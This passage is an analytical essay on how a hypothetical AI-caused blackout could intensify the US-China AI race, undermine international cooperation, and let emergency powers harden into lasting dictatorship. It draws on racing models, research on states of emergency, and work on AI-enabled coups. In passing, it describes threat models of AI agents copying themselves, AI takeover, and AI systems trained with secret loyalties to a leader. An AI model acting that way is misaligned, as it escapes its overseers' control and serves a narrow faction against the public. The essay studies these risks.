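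In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace, an arrangement they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centers. Since every state would expect this, none would try.

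The proposal has the advantage of relying on each state's self-interest instead of on trust. But it requires governments to know how far a rival has progressed, and to agree roughly on what counts as a bid for dominance. It could also make accidents more dangerous. If governments expected one another to sabotage AI projects, a fire at a Chinese data center a month after the blackout would look like American revenge. Mueller notes that attackers could keep cyberattacks and sabotage secret, which makes it hard to deter them by threatening punishment. That secrecy would also make it hard for a government to prove its innocence.

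### More money and less caution

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but it suggested that Soviet rockets could reach American cities. Within a year, the United States created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and passed a law to fund education in science and foreign languages. It also rushed its first attempt to launch a satellite, in December 1957. The rocket rose about a meter, fell back and exploded in front of the press.

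Sputnik also strengthened a false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Clare writes that mistaken American estimates of the Soviet arsenal helped drive the early nuclear arms race. The world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986. Sputnik was only one cause of that growth, which began before its launch in 1957.

There is therefore much better evidence that a shock increases funding than that it makes people careless. Clare's clearest example of lost caution comes from later in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly kept developing biological weapons, partly to gain a military advantage. Accidental releases from its facilities killed dozens of people.

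Sputnik was also a rival's success, so building more rockets was an obvious response, whereas the blackout would be an American failure and the obvious lesson would be to use AI more carefully. The blackout would have an effect like Sputnik's only if officials blamed China or decided that only better AI could protect the country from the next attack. People can easily reach that second conclusion, as OpenAI did when it advised defenders to make more use of its models after the 2026 breach.

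People may also think a dangerous technology is more dangerous in foreign hands. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, recounts the philosopher David Chalmers's discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. Chalmers asked whether the military might try to prevent the creation of very advanced AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Someone who reasoned this way might not want to slow down after a disaster.

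Practical limits could still slow the race. Data centers need a lot of electricity, and a country short of transformers would have trouble building more data centers. Whether the blackout sped up AI development would depend on what leaders wanted and how much of the industry survived.

### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

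A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The maximum capability *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *μ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

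Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. They begin with the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and has now made that victory riskier, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when:

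s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose total safety. More enmity and more teams both make the race more dangerous.

The outcome changes if everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and has chosen safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake it only by accepting a safety level of about *s* − Δ. That is then the value of overtaking, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader can be as careful as it likes until overtaking becomes worthwhile, which happens at:

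s = Δ / e

With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Information can therefore be harmful, because teams that know they are nearly level will cut precautions to almost nothing, while teams that don't know where they stand have no particular reason to do so. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the largest risks.

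The chance of disaster under their formulas, for some example values, is:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These percentages show how the danger changes with each input, but they are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *e* or *μ* in the real world. In the model, it is always at least as safe for teams to know no one's capability as to know their own or everyone's. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as the third row shows.

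A disaster would probably affect enmity the most. If the United States and China are modeled as two teams that can see each other's progress, with enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and *μ* at 2, the chance of disaster is 23%. If the blackout made each side hate the idea of the other's success, raising *e* to 1, the chance would rise to 42%. If they instead recognized a common danger and *e* fell to 0.25, it would drop to about 12%. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe a team that preferred a disaster to its rival's victory. A government that thought its rival had killed tens of thousands of its citizens might come close to that preference.

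A disaster could raise or lower the number of teams. The American government might merge its leading companies into one national project, which would usually reduce the danger. Other countries might stop trusting American and Chinese models and start building their own, which would usually increase it. Investigators might also reveal how capable each side's systems were. A disaster would have less effect on *μ*, which depends mostly on the technology, but rules that slowed testing would increase the advantage of ignoring them.

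The model leaves out what developers could learn from a disaster, because its teams already know exactly how likely each safety level is to cause one. Real developers may be underestimating the danger, and a blackout that corrected this could make them more careful even if enmity rose.

Newer models differ on how much this would help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which each side fears that the other will deploy advanced AI first. A catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, so its size doesn't affect the choice between acting first and letting the rival act first, and both sides race however large the catastrophe might be. By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. The firms can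 race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The difference depends largely on whether slowing down makes a company or country safer, or only lets a rival cause the same disaster first.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder to maintain a slower pace. In a long relationship, seeing what a rival is doing lets a team check that both are holding back. The earlier result that ignorance is safer applies to a single race, where seeing a close rival gives a team a reason to cut corners.

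### Whether a faster race could be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, whose paper appears in the same volume as Brundage's, disputes the idea that racing is the main danger. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. During this period, states cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that a state's defensive preparations can frighten its neighbors into arming themselves, and cites the crises of 1945 to 1962 in Berlin, Korea and Cuba as examples of the danger. She thinks moving quickly and openly would shorten this period. AGI might then help leaders avoid misunderstandings by simulating how a rival would interpret a sanction or a blockade.

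Brundage thinks the speed of the race causes the danger. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by the time he wrote, outside testers had between a few days and a few weeks to examine one. He also cites RAND researchers who found that the leading companies were years away from being able to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. A faster race could therefore let states and groups obtain dangerous systems they had not built.

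Kreps's argument depends on moderate openness, enough for governments to see one another's test results and roughly how much computing power they use. She admits that a state that revealed its progress could lose out to one that kept quiet. A disaster that each side suspected the other of causing would make openness less likely, so her case for moving fast would be weakest after the blackout. Her warning about uncertainty would still apply. Governments would have good reason to demand information about each other's AI systems while withholding information about their own.

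Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it encourages opponents to race too. People who favor racing think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. This is no longer true if the danger from losing control of AI is large enough and restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely. A disaster could help leaders see this, but only if they still believed that the other side might reciprocate restraint.

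### Losing cooperation on other dangers

Governments that distrust each other also cooperate less on unrelated problems. In 2022, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States to protest American actions over Taiwan. That year, according to reports that Clare cites, Russia's delegation hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention after the invasion of Ukraine worsened relations with the West.

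After the blackout, the United States might stop exchanging data on new diseases with China and expel Chinese researchers. Joint work on AI safety would probably end too. If a dangerous virus escaped from a laboratory several years later, other countries might hear about it several weeks late because the data exchange had ended. Most of the added danger would come from outbreaks that the earlier cooperation could have stopped, so the effect is difficult to measure.

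An intense AI race might harm AI safety most directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says such a race would leave less time to solve the alignment problem, reduce cooperation on safety research, and increase secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder. Officials might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of an AI system if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A government could also use the foreign threat to justify keeping emergency powers at home.

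Hostility can also have good effects. Tomasik notes that rivals who stopped sharing safety research would probably stop sharing capabilities research too, which would slow them both down. Countries that distrusted each other might also adopt different policies, making them less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. And some cooperation can survive intense rivalry, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both helped eradicate smallpox during the Cold War.

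### How much risk great-power conflict adds

Clare, also known as poppinfresh, used a model to estimate the existential risk from great-power war at 1% to 2% by 2100. He described three ways in which rivalry between great powers could lead to existential catastrophe. Tension could worsen other risks without any fighting. A war could itself destroy humanity or its prospects. Or people could survive a war but be left more vulnerable to the next disaster or permanently ruled by the victor.

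Clare put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war that killed more people than the Second World War at about 10%. Almost all of the existential risk in his model comes from powerful new military technologies that armies would be more likely to use during a war. If a war did happen, he thought there was only about a one in 10,000 chance that it would leave survivors fatally vulnerable to another disaster, and a similar chance that the victor would establish permanent totalitarian rule.

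Several academics he consulted disliked the model. They thought it missed important feedback effects, such as new weapons making relations worse, and left out smaller states whose conflicts could draw in great powers.

In his later 80,000 Hours profile, Clare widened the range, putting the chance that a war this century would seriously damage the long-term future at between 0.05% and 2%. He did so although he thought a great-power war more likely than before, at about one in three by 2050. He wrote that "we really don't know" and that each of his estimates had serious weaknesses. One uses a statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which implies that any given war has at least a one-in-3,300 chance of causing extinction. Fifty wars in a century would then carry a risk of about 1.5%. Clare thinks this is too high, because it extrapolates from past wars to one more than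 a hundred times as deadly as the Second World War.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much existential risk the blackout might add. If the chance of a great-power war is 35% and the total existential risk from such a war is 1% to 2%, then each war that occurs carries a risk of roughly 3% to 6%. An AI disaster that made a war ten percentage points more likely would therefore add about 0.3 to 0.6 points of existential risk. The later profile gives a 45% chance of a great-power war over 77 years. Using its lower bound of 0.05% for existential risk, the same increase would add only about 0.01 points. Ten points is also a large increase for a single event to cause.

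Neither calculation includes how tension could affect AI development without a war, and that effect could easily be larger. If a disaster made the race dangerous enough to raise Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI by a fifth, it would add two percentage points. The case that great-power rivalry would make an AI disaster worse for the far future therefore depends more on racing than on war.

### What the Cuban Missile Crisis changed

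The Cuban Missile Crisis is the best-known case of a frightening event leading rivals to cooperate. In June 1963, eight months after the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teletype link between their capitals. That August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The agreements did less to slow the arms race. Testing continued underground, and the number of warheads worldwide kept growing for more than two decades. Tomasik cites a 1986 study by Ted Greenwood, who found no case in which an arms-control agreement had prevented the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build. The hotline reduced the chance of war by mistake, but a similar arrangement for AI could fail to slow the AI arms race.

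Sputnik and the Cuban missile crisis happened only five years apart, between the same rivals, but had very different effects. Americans saw Sputnik as evidence that the Soviet Union was winning. During the missile crisis, both governments realized that they could be destroyed in a war neither wanted. An AI disaster could be understood in either way. The blackout would be harder to see as a shared danger than the missile crisis was, because it would have killed tens of thousands of people in only one country, whose government might suspect the other of causing it deliberately. Few people died in the missile crisis, and both leaders knew how it had started.

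Brundage points out that governments set up the hotline only after a crisis had shown why they needed it. He would prefer them to agree now, before a disaster, on basic safety and security standards and on ways to verify compliance, such as tracking the advanced computer chips that AI training requires. He also suggests that they notify each other before releasing major new models.

### The United States and China in 2026

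American and Chinese leaders have begun to build such a channel before a disaster, despite poor relations between their countries. Before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In a White House memo, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

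The May summit did little about AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the new Board of Trade appeared to be meant for less sensitive goods, not advanced chips, AI or military technology. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration now calls "super intelligence", and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from the White House and China's State Council, which suggests that both governments wanted the channel. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through it.

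On November 10, before another summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The article also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The two governments are therefore cooperating to avoid an accidental war while continuing to race, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1963.

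A week after Bessent spoke, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had described it as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. The blackout would fit that description badly, because the model would be Chinese, but an American contractor would have modified it and American companies would be running it. The Chinese government might not know anything was wrong until the power failed, and its first message would be a denial, which American officials couldn't quickly check.

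## How emergency powers taken after an AI disaster could become permanent

While diplomats argued over who had caused the blackout, American officials would also have to prevent another one. They might order power companies to disconnect every AI agent, take over data centers, search private networks for copies of the model, and forbid anyone to publish new models. Most people would probably approve, since tens of thousands of Americans had just died. But the government might still hold these powers long after engineers had repaired the grid.

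A dictatorship that began this way could last for decades and still be recoverable. It would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever remove it, and AI might make such a regime possible for the first time.

### How temporary powers outlast a crisis

After a disaster, many frightened people will give up freedoms for protection, even ones they would normally defend. A president can act within hours, while a legislature may need weeks to debate, so legislators tend to give the president emergency powers and promise to review them later. Judges hesitate to strike down a security measure when a mistaken ruling could lead to deaths and the government holds most of the evidence.

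The new powers then gain defenders. The government sets up an agency to use them, and the agency hires staff and signs contracts. Its managers can argue for keeping it by citing a quiet year as evidence that it works, or another attack as evidence that it needs more money. Politicians have little reason to abolish it, since voters would blame them for the next disaster, and after twenty years many voters can't remember living without it.

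The economist Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the American government in the two world wars and the Great Depression. Government grew in each crisis and shrank afterwards, but not to where it would otherwise have been. Higgs was concerned more with what people came to accept as the government's business than with its spending. In 1917, for example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act to control dealings with Germany and its allies. Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every American bank in March 1933, more than 14 years after the fighting stopped.

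Crises can't explain all of this growth in government. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still ended up with a larger state than the United States, mostly because voters wanted pensions, schools and health care. The ratchet effect is easier to see in a single law.

On October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which made it easier for the government to search and wiretap people. Only one senator voted against it. Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, Section 215, let investigators demand business records. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had used the section to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. A federal oversight board found no case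 in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the attacks.

The government gave up some of its new powers and kept most, as Higgs would have predicted. But American elections and courts continued to work, and the worst abuse ended after the public learned of it. So a ratchet can greatly increase government power without producing a dictatorship.

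*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism could weaken a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive security apparatus, and populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. By that reasoning, the agency the government built after the blackout, and the politicians who won elections by promising to protect people from AI, could do more lasting harm than the original emergency decree.

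### Evidence that emergencies damage democracy

In 1930, three and a half weeks after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic, a hurricane killed 2,000 people. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and let him do whatever he thought the crisis required. He organized relief quickly and competently, and he kept the country under martial law until 1934, by which time he had silenced the opposition. His dictatorship lasted until 1961.

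In *State of Emergency* (2024), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that nine out of ten constitutions provide for states of emergency, and that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019. Few of those countries ended up with a dictator like Rafael Trujillo, so researchers have tried to measure how much a state of emergency raises that risk.

The best-known estimate comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. The study covered 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, combining records of declared emergencies with ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which asks more than 3,000 experts to judge how democratic each country is. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, after allowing for factors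 such as economic development and inequality.

These increases start from a low base. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75% increase would make it 3.5%. But in an article for the political science site Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney reported that 86% of the declines that happened alongside emergencies ended in the collapse of democracy. They explained that emergencies attract would-be autocrats because a leader who sends soldiers to close parliament risks an uprising, while one who uses emergency powers appears to be following the constitution and can argue that legislative limits shouldn't matter while the country is under attack.

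Democratic decline could instead lead to states of emergency, because a leader who already wants to dismantle democracy has a reason to declare one. Riots or an attempted coup could also cause both. After soldiers tried to overthrow him in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey used a state of emergency to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs, but he had been weakening his opponents for years before that. Trujillo was also a general who had taken power by force, and he might have become a dictator without the hurricane. Lührmann and Rooney's fever metaphor is consistent with this, because a fever is a symptom of an illness that can also make the patient worse.

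Storms avoid the problem because politicians cannot cause them. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) compared 47 island countries between 1950 and 2020, of which 35 had at least one major storm and 12 had none. It measured democracy with the Polity score, which runs from −10 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and controlled for permanent differences between countries, worldwide changes in each year, and each country's long-term trend.

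In the year after a major storm, an island country's democracy score was about 0.7 points lower than it would otherwise have been, or 3.45% of the 20-point scale. A different measure of storm intensity gave 4.25%. Scores had not been falling before the storms, and they stayed lower for a few years afterwards. Political rights also shrank. Rahman and colleagues found no such effect in coastal or landlocked countries, which they explain by size, since a storm can hit all of a small island but only part of a large country.

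They explain the decline with a simple game. After a storm, the government decides whether to provide relief and whether to rule more harshly, and citizens then decide whether to rebel. People who receive food and shelter have less reason to rebel, so the government can use relief to get them to accept stricter rule. In the blackout, officials who controlled generators and food would be in a similar position, and the damage would reach a third of the country. But a fall of 0.7 points is far smaller than the change from democracy to dictatorship, and evidence from small islands may not apply to a country like the United States.

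Evidence from natural disasters weakens the case that emergency powers save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, compared disaster deaths in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, allowing for the number of people affected. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the powers that a leader gains in an emergency, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights and censoring the press. By their main estimate, a score 0.18 higher, a typical difference between countries, was associated with about 16% more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the association.

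Their preferred explanation is that some governments use the disaster to strengthen themselves instead of concentrating on relief. However, formally declaring an emergency had no significant effect of its own. Constitutions also change so rarely that the comparison is mainly between different countries, and states with permissive constitutions may just have worse hospitals and emergency services in ways the controls missed. The result is a reason to doubt that sweeping powers save lives, but only weak evidence that they increase deaths.

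### The emergencies that ended

Most governments give emergency powers back. In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) tracked civil liberties and institutions in 850 emergencies. A fair share of countries returned to their earlier state very quickly, but some took a very long time or may never return. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the leader more power.

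Covid was the largest test of whether emergency powers become permanent. By early May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) tracked 144 countries for V-Dem, recording violations of democratic standards such as emergency measures with no end date, police abuse, and restrictions on journalists. Only 13 countries had no violations at any point in the first fifteen months. But the number with major violations fell from 37 in the second quarter of 2020 to 19 a year later, and the number with none rose from 17 to 34.

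Courts limited some of the emergency powers that governments claimed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lesotho's prime minister suspended parliament in March 2020, and the High Court ruled the next month that this was illegal. Judges in Malawi struck down a lockdown that legislators had not approved. In El Salvador, judges ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times. He ignored the rulings, and in May 2021 he had those judges removed.

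The pandemic also disrupted elections less than many people had feared. According to Kneuer and Wurster (2023), in *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule. In the first eight months of 2020, every democracy that postponed an election agreed on a new date. Kneuer and Wurster conclude that the pandemic mostly worsened existing problems and caused little new authoritarian rule.

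Hungary fits that pattern. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes how parliament passed a law in March 2020 that let Viktor Orbán, who had been concentrating power for a decade, rule by decree indefinitely. Parliament repealed the law in June, but the government soon declared a new emergency over the virus, and another in 2022 over the war in Ukraine.

Healthy democracies are not fully protected either. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies than in autocracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. One possible reason is that constitutions in autocracies forbid less, so there is less to violate. Breaking the law for a few months also does less harm where a court can later rule that the government acted unlawfully.

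The evidence therefore suggests that a government that respected limits on its power before an AI disaster would probably give up most of its emergency powers afterward, while a leader who already wanted to escape those limits would have a better chance of escaping them. But the reason for the Covid restrictions went away as vaccines arrived and deaths fell, which might not happen in an AI emergency.

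### What AI changes

A dangerous AI model is a file that people can copy, so after the blackout investigators might find it on ten thousand computers and never be sure they had found every copy. Officials could then truthfully say for decades that the emergency was not over.

Governments would also need unusually broad powers. To stop anyone from running or training such a model, they might track advanced chips, inspect data centers and require a license to develop AI. To stop people from sharing it, or to find an AI agent that had copied itself, they might want to scan private messages and shut down parts of the internet. A system that reads everyone's messages would be far more useful to a would-be dictator than controls on chips.

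The government would probably exempt itself from any restrictions on AI, because it would want strong AI for defense. That would leave the most capable systems in the hands of a few officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought treat this kind of exclusive access as one of the main dangers. They also worry about AI systems that officials openly build to obey one leader, and about systems given secret loyalties during training.

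They mainly argue that every ruler so far has needed other people. Dictators depend on soldiers to shoot, police to make arrests and clerks to keep records, and any of these people can refuse. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Security forces had gathered to stop them but held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi, the East German secret police, employed about 91,000 people full time that year, or one for every 180 citizens, and still could not read everything it collected.

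A government could use AI to read its citizens' communications. AI could also do the work of clerks and engineers who went on strike, and eventually control drones or robots that would fire if soldiers refused to. A regime with such machines could ignore public opinion, and could even do without its citizens' taxes if AI produced most of the country's wealth. How soon any of this becomes possible is uncertain, especially for robots, which still fail often at ordinary physical tasks, though surveillance needs much less new technology.

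In 2026, the American government was far from holding such powers. An executive order in June asked agencies to design a way for companies to disclose their models to the government, but disclosure would be voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On October 4, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, will help lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), and its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). A task force like this normally has only the powers its members already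 hold, but after a disaster it would be an obvious place to put new ones.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). A president, unlike a senator, can legally declare one, which unlocks more than a hundred special powers that Congress has written into various statutes. One of these, from 1934, covers radio stations, and government lawyers might try to extend it to mobile networks. People who want to restrain AI companies could end up strengthening a presidency they distrust.

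A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned whether an AI company could refuse to take part in some military uses of its models. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

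A presidential memorandum issued in the same week as the June order forbids suppliers to disable or modify AI that American forces depend on unless the government approves, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. There are good reasons for this rule. A supplier could otherwise switch off a system in the middle of a battle, and executives at companies like Anthropic are not elected to make that decision. But as machines replace soldiers and clerks, fewer people are left who can refuse an unlawful order. A supplier might be one of them, and the memorandum limits its ability to refuse.

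### From a long dictatorship to an existential catastrophe

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the Soviet Union and Maoist China softened largely because their founders died and the successors believed less strongly in the system. Citizens and officials could also see that people lived better in freer countries. Caplan thought a totalitarian world government would be much more stable, because there would be no freer countries to compare it with. He guessed there was a 5% chance that one would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

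AI could also remove the problem of succession. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI systems could preserve a regime's goals in detail for as long as the regime had the resources to run them. Human institutions drift because each generation reinterprets what the last one wanted. AI systems could store exact copies of their goals in many places, compare the copies, and correct any that had changed. Writing for Forethought in 2025, MacAskill added that advanced technology might also let a ruler live indefinitely.

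Even so, several things would have to go wrong between the blackout and a lock-in. The leader would have to turn emergency powers into a dictatorship. The regime would need AI that could replace the cooperation of its citizens. It would also have to dominate the rest of the world, or share it with equally durable regimes, because otherwise foreign rivals could outgrow or defeat it. Finally, for the lock-in to be an existential catastrophe, the regime would have to waste most of what humanity could have achieved. A permanent government that was merely unpleasant, and that allowed science, art and comfortable lives to flourish, might not be one.

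For illustration, suppose the chances of these steps after a blackout in a leading AI country were 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones. The chance of all four would be 0.2%. But the steps make one another more likely. A government with loyal and highly capable AI would find it easier to dominate other countries, and the first dictator to reach that position could stop anyone else from catching up. If the chances were instead 20%, 50%, 50% and 50%, the chance of all four would be 2.5%. The existential risk that the disaster adds is smaller than either figure, because a leader might seize permanent power with AI even without the blackout.

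The second step is especially uncertain after an AI disaster. If the disaster happened because nobody could reliably control AI, a dictator could not safely hand the army or police over to it, and trying to do so might lead to an AI takeover instead of a lasting dictatorship. A strict ban on AI that officials also obeyed would leave the regime dependent on human soldiers and police. The risk of permanent dictatorship is greatest if engineers learn to make AI obedient while the emergency powers are still in force.

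A dictatorship that eventually fell could still add to existential risk while it lasted. A regime that punished people for reporting bad news might hide a dangerous AI experiment until it was too late to stop it, much as the Soviet government at first hid the Chernobyl accident.

### The case for strong central control

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument that much stronger control might be necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day humanity might draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon with a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. In any large population, a few people would want to use such a weapon, and ordinary policing couldn't stop all of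 them.

Bostrom argues that if a technology makes mass destruction easy enough, civilization will probably be devastated unless it has extremely effective policing and some way to make all countries cooperate. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers step in when they see something suspicious. He does not recommend building it now and acknowledges that it could support a tyranny, but he claims that in some possible worlds nothing weaker would work. An AI that let any competent student design a pandemic would come close to being such a technology.

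MacAskill worries that rival powers could still cause a setback after superintelligence arrives, which is a related argument for a unipolar world, in which a single power dominates. That power might prevent wars and stop anyone from releasing an engineered virus. In the example with a 10% existential risk in each run and a 10% chance of a setback, preventing every setback would reduce existential risk by 0.9 percentage points. But if concentrating power this way raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one point, the world would be slightly worse off. With a 50% chance of a setback, the reduction would be 4.5 points, and some risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

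The crucial question is how much control the danger requires. If training a dangerous model takes a large data center and chips that only a few factories can make, governments can monitor those places and leave everyone else alone, just as inspectors monitor uranium enrichment without reading ordinary people's mail. As chips become cheaper and methods more efficient, more people could build such a model, and effective control would require watching more of them. Bostrom's argument would then be strongest, and so would the worry about who ran the system. Under central control, one authority's mistakes would also affect everyone, which matters if that authority is itself using AI it does not fully understand.

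### Sunset clauses and other limits

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, so inaction ends a power instead of preserving it. The Patriot Act's sunset clauses had mixed results. Congress made most of the expiring provisions permanent at the first opportunity, but recurring deadlines on Section 215 forced new votes. The 2015 deadline came after Snowden's revelations, when reformers had enough support to end the bulk collection of telephone records.

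A deadline does little to limit emergency powers if the person who holds them can extend it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents of both parties renewed the emergency declared on September 14, 2001 for more than twenty years. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in March 2019 when Congress tried to end the emergency over a wall on the Mexican border.

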